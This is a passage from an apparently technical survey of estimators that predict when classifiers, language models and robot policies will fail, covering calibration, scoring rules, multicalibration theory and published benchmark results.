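The slope is negative when e is below q and positive when e is above it, so the loss is lowest at e = q. Squared error is also lowest there, but cross-entropy penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily. An estimate of 0 for a task that fails has a squared error of 1 and an infinite cross-entropy, so a few wrong labels can distort the estimates more under cross-entropy.

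This argument applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the fitting data. An estimator that uses only answer length will learn the failure rate at each length. If 60% of long answers failed in the fitting data, it will estimate a 60% chance of failure for long answers, even on a new set of tasks where only 20% of long answers fail.

The mix of successes and failures matters too. For the real-robot tests in *SAFE* (2025), researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. An estimator fitted to balanced records treats failure as a 50% event before it considers any evidence. If failures look the same in use but make up only 10% of runs, its estimates need this correction:

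real odds of failure = estimated odds × (0.1 / 0.9)

An estimate of 0.5 then means a real chance of 10%, and an estimate of 0.9 means 50%. AUROC would not reveal the error. Correcting it requires the records for step 6 to have the same mix of successes and failures as real use.

A suitable loss also can't prevent overfitting, where an estimator learns chance patterns in its training data. In the experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, models fine-tuned without a safeguard against overfitting had an average ECE of 0.299. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions cut the average ECE to 0.108. The AUROC barely changed, rising from 0.702 to 0.716.

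### Five ways to build an estimator

Estimators differ mainly in which information they can use and how much of the network the fitting can change.

| Construction | Input | What the fitting changes | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | An existing estimate | One or two numbers | Labels only | Usually leaves the ranking as it was |
| Probe | The system's activations | A small classifier | Access to the activations | Can use only what the frozen activations already make available |
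| Extra output head trained with the system | The system's activations | The new head and the system's own weights | Training the whole network | Can change the behaviour that the labels describe |
| Fine-tuned copy | The task, and often the answer | The copy's weights, or a small set added to them | Training, and a second model to run | Can overfit, and goes out of date when the original changes |
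| Separate model | The task, the answer and other visible output | The separate model's weights | Training, and a second model to run | Has no access to the system's activations |

Probes take little computation to run. The detectors in *SAFE* added less than a millisecond to each prediction by the robot's model. Sampling ten actions instead of one, as an agreement method would require, made two such models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start. Each training run by Kapoor and colleagues took one to three GPU-days on a machine with four graphics processors. After that, an estimate needs only one pass through the model. The sampling method they compared it with needed ten answers per question and another model to group them by meaning.

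Grading errors affect every construction in the table. If the true failure rate is q, the grader passes a share a of the failures and rejects a share b of the successes, then the estimator learns

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

An estimator trained on a grader's verdicts learns to predict how often the grader records a failure, including when the grader is wrong. If a system fails 2% of the time, and the grader rejects 5% of successes and accepts 5% of failures, the recorded failure rate is 6.8%. More data won't fix this, because the estimator is correctly predicting the grader's verdicts. Recalibrating and testing with the same grader won't reveal the problem either. The problem is worst for reliable systems, where false rejections can easily outnumber real failures. These systems also provide few failures to learn from, since a thousand attempts at a 2% failure rate yield about twenty.

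Estimators can also rely on style or length when these correlate with failure in the records. Hathidara's step-and-length predictor showed how well an estimator can score using such shortcuts. To check for this, researchers can fit a second estimator to length and formatting alone and measure how much better the full estimator predicts failure.

Old records also become less relevant when the system changes, as it does on purpose when the estimator serves as a reward.

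### Image classifiers

An image classifier gives each possible class a probability, using a function called softmax that makes the probabilities sum to one. The usual confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. But this score is often high even when the classifier is wrong.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) proposed a three-layer network that takes the classifier's raw class scores and learns to output 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, used a different target, the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If a classifier gives a photo of a cat 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", the target is 0.2 rather than the highest probability, 0.7.

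With K classes, a prediction must be correct if the model gives the true class a probability above 1/2, since no other class can have more. It must be wrong if that probability is below 1/K, since some other class must then have more than 1/K. Between those limits, the prediction could be right or wrong.

The true class is unknown when a classifier is in use, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to predict the probability the classifier assigns to it. ConfidNet has five layers and takes the classifier's internal features as input. They first froze the classifier and fitted ConfidNet by squared error. They then fine-tuned a copy of the classifier's feature layers for ConfidNet, so the classifier's own predictions did not change.

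| Images | AUROC, highest softmax probability | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simplest network | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred kinds | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| CamVid road scenes, pixel by pixel | 0.844 | 0.850 |

ConfidNet ranked errors better in every case, though by less than 0.01. The gains were larger on the measure Corbière and colleagues preferred, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which depends on how many of the flagged predictions are wrong. This area rose from 45% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from 38% to 57% on MNIST with the simplest network.

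Corbière and colleagues also tried plain right-or-wrong labels, which lowered the precision-recall figure on CIFAR-10 from 49.9% to 48.0%. They suspect that a graded target helps when errors are rare, because it also reflects how close each correct prediction came to being wrong. With the graded target, however, ConfidNet's output isn't a probability of success. A ten-class classifier can be right with a true-class probability of only 0.3, if no other class has a higher probability. The output therefore needs recalibration before anyone uses it as a failure estimate.

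ConfidNet was trained on the same images as the classifier, which made few errors on them. A second version was trained on a held-out tenth of the data to give it more errors to learn from. For the simplest MNIST network, this lowered the precision-recall figure from 57% to 33%, because such a small set contained no more errors than the training images. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of held-out ones, so the held-out images supplied plenty of errors, and training on them gave slightly better results.

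A comparison in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) also suggests that ConfidNet needs a lot of data. It scored 0.135 lower than the highest softmax probability did on a dataset of 360 examples, but only 0.004 lower on one of 130,064.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues tested ConfidNet and other methods on more datasets, including blurred or otherwise altered images and kinds of image missing from training. They measured the error rate among the predictions a user would keep, averaged over every possible confidence threshold. The table gives this rate as errors per 1,000 kept images, so lower is better. The middle column shows results for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax output over 50 passes with random parts of the network switched off.

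| Test images | Highest softmax probability | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| iWildCam wildlife photos | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| CAMELYON tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| CAMELYON, shifted test set | 143 | 151 | 132 |

No method beat the softmax scores across the whole range. ConfidNet halved the errors of the plain softmax score on the tissue slides but more than doubled them on the wildlife photos.

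Jaeger and colleagues reproduced the original AUROC result on CIFAR. ConfidNet ranked errors better than softmax with dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate, so fewer errors got through overall. AUROC doesn't capture this because it measures only how well a method ranks the errors that remain.

They also found that rounding may have made softmax look worse than it is in some published comparisons. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, many high probabilities round to exactly 1 and tie. For one highly accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 0.86 to 0.95. The effect was marginal for convolutional networks, the type that Corbière and colleagues used.

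### Language models

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the chance that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it writes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an output head to their language models to predict P(IK), then used a cross-entropy loss to train the head and the rest of the network together. They also tried having the model write the estimate as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gain.

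"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes two versions of a 52-billion-parameter model. One was trained only on trivia questions, and the other on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction (LAMBADA) and short Python functions. Neither training set included the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
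|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but transferred only partly to other tasks, where its estimates of success were mostly too low. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well but had a poor Brier score, so most of its error was in the level of the estimates. On LAMBADA, it gave low estimates to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would have scored. Training on four tasks improved ranking on GSM8K, but the estimates there went from mostly too low to too high. Even with more varied training data, the estimates still needed to be recalibrated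 on the new task.

The estimates responded sensibly to extra information that had played no part in training. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Partial hints for maths problems also raised P(IK), even when they were incorrect, but correct hints raised it more.

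P(IK) could be measuring how hard a question is for any model, rather than what a particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pretraining data. A's average P(IK) was 46% on trivia questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what each model knew, but the gaps of five to seven points are small.

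They then trained each model to predict the other's results. For B's results, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For A's results, the choice of starting model made no difference. Kapoor and colleagues also found that capable models could learn to estimate the correctness of other models' answers without access to their internals. If much of an estimator's skill comes from judging how difficult questions are, it may keep some of its ranking ability after the system changes. But it will make mistakes on questions where the old and new versions differ, and Wang and colleagues found that older estimators did worse on those questions.

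Kapoor and colleagues estimated success after the model had answered, so their estimators had both the question and the proposed answer. They compared three constructions:

- a probe on the last layer of the frozen model;
- the same probe with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to the model so that training can change its activations;
- LoRA combined with a P(True) question about the answer.

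On multiple-choice MMLU questions, the frozen probe was enough to beat the untrained methods. When the researchers removed the answer options and had the models write answers, good results required LoRA. The original activations evidently didn't contain the relevant information in a form that a small probe could use. Even so, an average AUROC of 0.716 leaves many wrong answers ranked above right ones.

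### Robots

*SAFE* applies the same approach to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers run the model on many tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. They don't need to mark when a run went wrong. They then train a small network on these labels, using activations from the model's last layer as input.

One version is an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step. It trains with cross-entropy at every step against the run's final label, so its output at each step estimates the chance that the run will fail. The other version, an MLP, scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Its training loss is a form of absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule, and its running total can exceed 1, so the total is a ranking score rather than a probability. The total can also rise just because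 a run lasts longer, which would improve the ranking if failed runs tend to be longer.

The researchers kept some tasks out of the fitting data and averaged AUROC over four combinations of model and simulator.

| Method | Tasks in the fitting data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 |
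| Trained MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 |

The distance method also uses labelled runs and the model's activations, but it trains no network. It almost matched the trained detectors on familiar tasks, so the network's main benefit was on new ones. The method that measures the spread of sampled actions uses no outcome labels, and it scored almost the same on both groups of tasks. It was 0.07 behind the MLP on new tasks and 0.10 behind on familiar ones. The test on new tasks was small, with three tasks in one simulator and one per robot type in the other, though the researchers repeated it with different splits.

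The detector raises an alarm when a run's score exceeds a limit set by conformal prediction. The limit can change from moment to moment, and it is calculated from past successful runs so that a chosen share of them, such as 95%, stay below it from start to finish. With a 95% share, at most 5% of new successful runs should trigger a false alarm, provided they resemble the old ones. That guarantee doesn't automatically extend to new tasks, and it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

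The limit has to cover the whole run because a robot produces a new score at every step. Mahato and Ren instead set their threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from individual steps. Their best probe averaged 3.3 separate warnings per run without visual disturbance, even on the runs used to set the threshold.

Collecting failures can be harder for robots than for language models, because a failed run may damage the robot or its surroundings. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, add that no labelled dataset can cover all the ways a robot can fail. Their method, FIPER, learns from a few successful runs and combines two warning signs.

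FIPER uses two signs of likely failure. The first is unfamiliar input. FIPER takes a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network copies poorly on unfamiliar observations, so the size of the mismatch measures novelty. The second sign is uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples a batch of possible actions and calculates their entropy, which is high when the actions are scattered. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may produce two very different actions that are both good.

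FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Requiring both answers the objection in *SAFE* that detectors based on novelty alone are a poor fit for general-purpose robots, which often meet unfamiliar tasks they can handle. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER was more accurate and gave earlier warnings than existing methods across five simulated and real environments.

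Like the detectors in *SAFE*, FIPER uses conformal thresholds that limit false alarms on successful runs. The guarantee requires separate runs for training the novelty detector and setting the thresholds, but Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both and found this worked well in practice. Without failure data, they can't give a matching guarantee for catching failures. A robot that confidently makes the same mistake in a familiar scene could fail without showing either warning sign. FIPER also can't estimate how likely a failure is, because successful runs alone don't show how often the robot fails.

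## When an outcome-trained estimator can beat the model's own estimate

Outcome labels are worth collecting only if the estimator trained on them is more accurate than the model's own estimate. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is possible only if the model's probabilities are wrong on average for some group of cases that the estimator can identify.

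### The loss a prediction implies

Their theory starts from a predictor that outputs a probability p that an event will happen, such as a borrower defaulting. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the predictor's loss is the squared error (y − p)², as in the Brier score. If p is the true probability, the expected loss is p(1 − p).

Every prediction therefore implies an estimate of its own loss. A prediction of 0.8 implies an expected loss of 0.16, and 0.99 implies about 0.01. This estimate needs no extra training, but it can be wrong if p is wrong.

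A loss predictor is a second model fitted to the losses the first one actually incurred. Researchers run the predictor on cases with known outcomes, calculate each loss and train the second model on those losses by ordinary regression. Its advantage is the reduction in squared error compared with the implied estimate:

advantage = mean of (loss − p(1 − p))² − mean of (loss − fitted estimate)²

Suppose a predictor outputs 0.8 for everyone in two equally large groups, but the event happens to 95% of the first group and 65% of the second.

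| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True rate | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Implied loss | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual mean loss | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The predictor is calibrated overall, because the two true rates average 0.8. Its implied loss is also right on average, since 0.07 and 0.25 average 0.16. But a loss predictor that can tell the groups apart will estimate 0.07 for one and 0.25 for the other. Each estimate is 0.09 away from the implied loss, so the squared error falls by 0.09², or 0.0081, from 0.0576 to 0.0495. This 14% reduction is modest because individual losses are still either 0.04 or 0.64, and no one can tell in advance which.

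The same information could improve the predictor itself. If the predictor output 0.95 for the first group and 0.65 for the second, its mean loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.1375. Its implied losses would then match its actual losses, so the loss predictor would have no advantage.

The example follows a general formula. Let r be the true rate among cases that look identical to the loss predictor. Their expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)(1 − 2p), so the best possible loss predictor has

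advantage = mean of (1 − 2p)² × (r − p)²

In the example, this is 0.6² × 0.15², which is again 0.0081. The advantage is zero if r equals p everywhere.

### Multicalibration and the equivalence

Calibration only requires predictions to be right on average among all cases with the same prediction. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical predictor that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history. There are few such patients, so they barely affect the overall calibration error.

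Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that predictions be calibrated within every subgroup that a given class of tests can pick out. In the version Gollakota and colleagues use, a test c gives each case a weight between −1 and 1, which can depend on the prediction and on other information about the case. The multicalibration error is the largest value that any test in the class produces for

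|mean of c × (y − p)|

In the two-group example, a test that weights everyone by 1 gives an error of zero, while one that weights the first group by 1 and the second by −1 gives an error of 0.15.

Gollakota and colleagues proved that finding a loss predictor with an advantage is essentially the same task as finding a multicalibration error. If a loss predictor has an advantage of A, the model whose loss it predicts must have a multicalibration error of at least A/2. The test that reveals this error is the difference between the fitted and implied losses, multiplied by (1 − 2p). Conversely, if a test of this form shows an error of β, adding a correction to the implied loss gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β², so an error of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01.

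The loss predictor also shows where the predictor is wrong. When p is above 0.5, the prediction is too high if the fitted loss is above the implied loss, and too low if it is below. In the example, the fitted loss of 0.25 shows that 0.8 is too high for the second group.

With squared error, an outcome-trained estimator can't improve on the model's own loss estimate at p = 0.5, because the loss is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every case therefore estimates its loss exactly, even if the event happens 90% of the time. The factor (1 − 2p)² in the formula is zero at p = 0.5 and small nearby. This could matter for language models, since P(True) without examples in the prompt was mostly near 50% in the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses that have this problem at different values of p.

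Failure estimates can avoid the problem by predicting a different loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, whose expected value is the probability of failure. If a classifier chooses the more likely of two answers, a prediction of 0.8 implies a failure estimate of 0.2. The actual failure rates in the example are 0.05 and 0.35, so an outcome-trained estimator would have an advantage of 0.15², or 0.0225. This advantage has no factor of (1 − 2p)² to shrink it near 0.5.

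### What the estimator has access to

How much an estimator can gain depends on the information it receives. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

| Information available | What an advantage reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction only | Ordinary miscalibration | Recalibration |
| The prediction and the input | Miscalibration in a group that the input identifies | A separate model that reads the question |
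| The prediction, the input and a representation of it | Miscalibration in a group that the representation helps to identify | A probe on the activations |

A loss predictor given only the model's prediction cannot help in the two-group example, because every case has the same prediction of 0.8. It can still help when a model's estimates are too high overall, as recalibration did for GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of its patches.

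A model computes its activations from the input, so in principle they add no information for an estimator large enough to run the model itself. A small probe can't do that computation, but the activations may make a useful distinction easy for it to find. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared the layers of language models from eight families in over 100 languages. Confidence was best calibrated at the final layer for English, but at late-intermediate layers for nearly all other languages. For those languages, taking confidence only from the final layer loses a useful signal available earlier in the network.

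A representation can also come from outside the model, and it may then contain information the model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network that screens X-rays for a medical condition. A hospital using it may also have a doctor's observations and the patient's medical history. Suppose the two groups in the earlier example look identical on an X-ray but differ in medical history. Then 0.8 is the best prediction anyone could make from the image, and further training on images won't improve it. The hospital can still gain the full advantage of 0.0081 by using its records.

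### Networks with a second head

Some networks have two output heads, one for the prediction and one for its expected loss. Both heads use the same late-layer activations. If the second head estimates the loss much better than the first head's output does, those activations contain information about the outcome that the first head did not use. Training pushes the first head to use that information, so the second head's advantage should be small by the end.

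Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, give a reason to expect that a small network usually can't find systematic errors in a well-trained larger one. If a small network of k nodes can pick out cases where a larger predictor is wrong on average, attaching it to the predictor would correct the error and reduce the loss. When the predictor is already close to the best for its size, this is possible only if k extra nodes would substantially lower the best achievable loss. That can happen at only a limited number of sizes, because the loss starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0. For k = 100 and multicalibration errors above about 0.1, the theorem allows at most 10,200 such sizes.

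The theorem assumes a network with nearly the lowest possible loss on the whole distribution of cases. It doesn't show that gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, will find one, or how much data that would take. An overfitted network can have a very low loss on its training data but a loss far above the minimum on new cases, so an estimator trained on held-out outcomes may beat the network's own estimate.

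A second head may still be useful. During training, it could influence the shared layers and reveal groups that the prediction head handles badly. It also helps when the main output doesn't imply a loss. For example, Segment Anything outlines objects in images. An outline alone gives no estimate of its accuracy, but the model also has a module that predicts how closely each outline will overlap the correct one.

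### Tests on tables and images

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on a bank's marketing. They trained six kinds of predictor and fitted four kinds of loss predictor to each, using the input features and the predictor's output. They measured multicalibration error as the largest calibration error across 13 subgroups in one dataset and 15 in the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender.

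Loss predictors had a larger advantage when the original predictor had a higher multicalibration error. Naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees were poorly calibrated, and the advantage over them was larger in the subgroups with the worst calibration. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated, so loss predictors had a negligible advantage over them, even within subgroups. The theorem already guarantees a link between multicalibration error and the loss predictor's advantage, so the experiment mainly shows that ordinary regression can find the errors with a realistic amount of data. However, both datasets were small tables with a few features per case.

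*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) applies the theory to classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. It defines ranking error as the accuracy a classifier loses by answering the inputs it selects instead of the same number of inputs it is most likely to get right. The paper states that this error is at most √(2A), where A is the best available advantage in predicting which answers are right.

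That bound can fail when a classifier keeps only a few inputs. Suppose a classifier is right 60% of the time and gives every input a confidence of 60%, but is always right on a particular 1% of inputs. A loss predictor that identifies this 1% has an advantage of about 0.0016, so the bound would limit the ranking error to 0.06. But if the classifier keeps only 1% of inputs, perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy, while ranking by its own confidence would give about 60%, so the ranking error is about 0.4. The published proof drops a factor of 1/c, where c is the share of inputs kept. A bound of √(2A/c) holds if the loss predictor can be any function of the input, and in this case it allows an error of up to 0.57. A small advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that the few most confident answers are ranked well.

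Rabanser and Papernot also trained image classifiers on 80% of the training images and fitted loss predictors to the rest, using the classifiers' late-layer features. On CIFAR-100, the loss predictors' advantage over ordinary softmax confidence grew considerably during training, even with temperature scaling, but it hardly changed for an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-10, it hardly changed for any method. They conclude that a classifier is effectively optimal when the loss predictor can't improve on its confidence. But their plots show the change in advantage since the first pass through the training data, so a flat line could also mean that an early advantage persisted.

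### Applying the result to language models

The theorem covers binary events, but a language model can write any answer, so researchers apply it by treating "this answer is correct" as the event and the model's confidence as p. An estimator trained to predict correctness then plays the same role as a loss predictor. If it has a lower Brier score than the model's confidence, the difference between the two estimates can be used to find a group of answers for which the confidence is wrong.

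*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a real case much like the two-group example. The researchers took confidence scores for answers from Qwen3-8B and corrected them to be calibrated within each topic. Among computer-security questions with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. They divided these answers according to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning considered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the other 53 answers, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

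Judging by the percentages, the first group had only 34 answers, and the researchers chose this case as an illustration. But correcting for features of the reasoning as well as topic also lowered the Brier score on all four of their benchmarks, by 4.5% to 15.0%.

We have less reason to expect multicalibration from a language model's stated confidence than from a classifier's probabilities. Pretraining directly reduces the error of next-token probabilities, which may be why base models were well calibrated when they chose among lettered exam options. It doesn't directly reduce the error of a percentage the model writes about its own answer. An outcome-trained estimator could therefore have a large advantage over stated confidence even if the network were close to optimal at predicting text.

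The theorem assumes that the fitting and test cases come from the same distribution. Fedorova and colleagues' predictors also need labelled examples that represent the intended use, and each worked best on its own benchmark.

The theorem also doesn't cover training that rewards a model for lowering the estimate. It compares two estimates of a fixed predictor's loss, but such training changes the model's answers. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this problem by never using their scores as a reward or training signal.

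## Calibration compared in language models and agents

A fitted estimator can improve on a model's own confidence only when that confidence is wrong for a group of cases the estimator can identify. Xiao and colleagues measured this improvement for ten language models from five families. They also tested whether a model has any information about its own mistakes that an outside predictor can't learn.

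### The Generalized Correctness Model

Eight of the models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each answered about 14,000 MMLU questions in free text. The responses averaged 198 tokens, and a judge model marked each one right or wrong. For each model, about 10,000 marked responses were used for fitting, about 3,500 for testing and the remaining 5% for recalibration. Every model had the same test questions, so no test question appeared in the fitting data.

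The predictor is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Its prompt gives the name of the model that answered, the question and the response, followed by the P(True) question about that response. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the right word, "yes" or "no". A single-target predictor is trained on one model's record, while the Generalized Correctness Model (GCM) is trained on all eight.

| Predictor | Llama3.1-8B's answers, ECE | Llama3.1-8B's answers, AUROC | Gemma3-27B's answers, ECE | Gemma3-27B's answers, AUROC |
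|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, P(True) | 0.219 | 0.807 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Untrained, written percentage | 0.160 | 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| Trained on that model's record | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| GCM | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |
| GCM, recalibrated | 0.020 | 0.890 | 0.016 | 0.865 |

The untrained rows for Llama and Gemma most likely show Qwen3-8B's estimates of those models' answers, not the models' estimates of their own. In a separate test without training, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.819 on Llama3.1-8B's answers, while Llama3.1-8B had 0.717 on its own. The 0.807 in the table is much closer to Qwen3-8B's score. The paper isn't fully consistent, since one sentence in an appendix refers to Llama3.1-8B's own confidences. If the rows are Qwen3-8B's, the table shows how much outcome training improves an outside judge's estimates, but it doesn't directly measure self-predicted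 ones.

Other tests in the paper do compare the GCM with models' confidence in their own answers.

| Model that answered | Its own P(True), ECE | Its own P(True), AUROC | GCM, ECE | GCM, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.200 | 0.584 | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 | 0.643 | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 | 0.861 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The GCM did better on both measures for all three models. Phi-3-mini's average confidence was close to its actual success rate, but its confidence ranked its answers poorly. Qwen3-32B ranked its own answers almost as well as the GCM did, and the difference of 0.016 could be due to chance. Qwen3-32B's main fault was that its average confidence didn't match its success rate, which is much easier to fix than poor ranking.

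Better ranking lets a system that can decline questions answer more of them within the same error limit. When at most 5% of the answers given could be wrong, using the GCM to select among Llama3-70B's answers gave 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than using Llama3-70B's own confidence, and 10.8% more than using a single-target predictor.

### Level and ranking

For Llama3.1-8B's answers, training on that model's record cut the ECE by 0.20, nearly all of it, and raised the AUROC by 0.05. Adding the other seven models' records raised the AUROC by another 0.033 but slightly increased the ECE. So most of the visible improvement from outcome training is in the level of the estimates, while pooling models improves their ranking.

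A small sample of graded answers is enough to correct the level of the estimates. Xiao and colleagues applied the GCM, trained only on MMLU, to Llama3.1-8B's answers on TriviaQA, then fitted a smooth curve to 5% of the TriviaQA records, about 700 graded answers.

| Predictor of TriviaQA answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, P(True) | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Trained on TriviaQA record | 0.023 | 0.895 |
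| GCM trained on MMLU | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| The same GCM, recalibrated on 5% | 0.031 | 0.896 |

Recalibration removed about 70% of the GCM's calibration error but, as expected, did not improve its ranking. The table lacks a row for untrained P(True) with the same recalibration. Its ECE would probably be low too, judging by the effect of Platt scaling on the reviews of coding patches, but its AUROC would still be about 0.84. The case for training a predictor on 10,000 outcomes, when 700 would be enough to correct the level of its estimates, therefore depends on a gain of 0.05 or 0.06 in AUROC.

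ECE also depends on training settings that have little to do with what the predictor has learned. A single-target predictor for Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.146 with a batch size of 1 (the weights change after every example), 0.025 with a batch size of 16, and 0.102 with a batch size of 128. Yet its yes-or-no predictions were most accurate at a batch size of 1, with 81.0% correct compared with 79.2% at 16. Choosing a predictor by ECE alone would have ruled out the most accurate version, although recalibration could have corrected much of its calibration error.

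To find out what the ranking depends on, the researchers removed information from the prompt. These are AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU.

| Information in the prompt | Single-target predictor | GCM |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The GCM predicts correctness better from the full response than from the chosen letter alone, so the explanation or its wording contains clues about correctness. Knowing which model answered helps less. Removing the model's name from the prompt with the chosen letter lowered the GCM's AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The GCM seems to have learned mostly which questions and answers models in general tend to get wrong.

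Part of the GCM's lead also comes from seeing more data. One pass through eight records gives it eight times as many examples as a single-target predictor gets. When Xiao and colleagues trained both until they began to overfit, the single-target predictor for Llama3.1-8B reached 0.894 and the GCM 0.912, which narrowed the GCM's lead from 0.033 to 0.018.

The pattern was similar on Spider, where models turn questions into database queries. For Llama3.1-8B, a new GCM trained on Spider cut the ECE from 0.352 to 0.023 and raised the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.929. But the labels came from exact matching, which can mark a query wrong for being written differently from the reference even if it returns the right data. Some of the untrained predictor's apparent overconfidence may therefore come from grading errors.

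### Transfer to new models and new datasets

The GCM was not trained on data from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. On their MMLU answers, it had ECEs of 0.017 and 0.029, and its AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.877 matched or beat those of predictors trained on those two models. A user could apply the GCM to a newly released model before collecting any outcomes, at least if that model answers in a similar way.

Transfer to new datasets was weaker, almost entirely because the level of the estimates was less accurate. The MMLU-trained GCM had an ECE of 0.105 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.029 for a GCM trained on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was nearly as high (0.896 compared with 0.905). P(IK) was also less well calibrated on new kinds of task. MMLU and TriviaQA both mainly test factual knowledge, so the GCM's AUROC here is weak evidence of how well it would transfer from exam questions to a field such as software.

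Training on both datasets raised AUROC slightly on each, but it made the estimates for Llama3.1-8B on TriviaQA somewhat less calibrated, with an ECE of 0.046.

Past outcomes can also improve a predictor's estimates without training. Xiao and colleagues searched a model's record for the five graded answers most similar to the new one and put them in the predictor's prompt. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, this raised the AUROC on Gemma3-27B's answers from 0.725 to 0.796 and cut the ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. The method didn't help Qwen3-8B. Each estimate took about 2.6 seconds, compared with an eighth of a second for the GCM.

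### Whether a model knows more about its own errors

A model has privileged self-knowledge if it has information about its own correctness that an equally capable outsider lacks. For instance, it might have an internal sign that a fact was hard to retrieve. If a model has such a sign and can use it, then after fine-tuning on its own record, it should predict its own failures better than another model fine-tuned on the same record can predict them.

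Xiao and colleagues found no such advantage. From the question alone, Llama3-70B correctly predicted whether it would succeed 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B correctly predicted whether Llama3-70B would succeed 78.2% of the time. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would score about as well as either model. AUROC is more informative here because it gives no credit for doing that.

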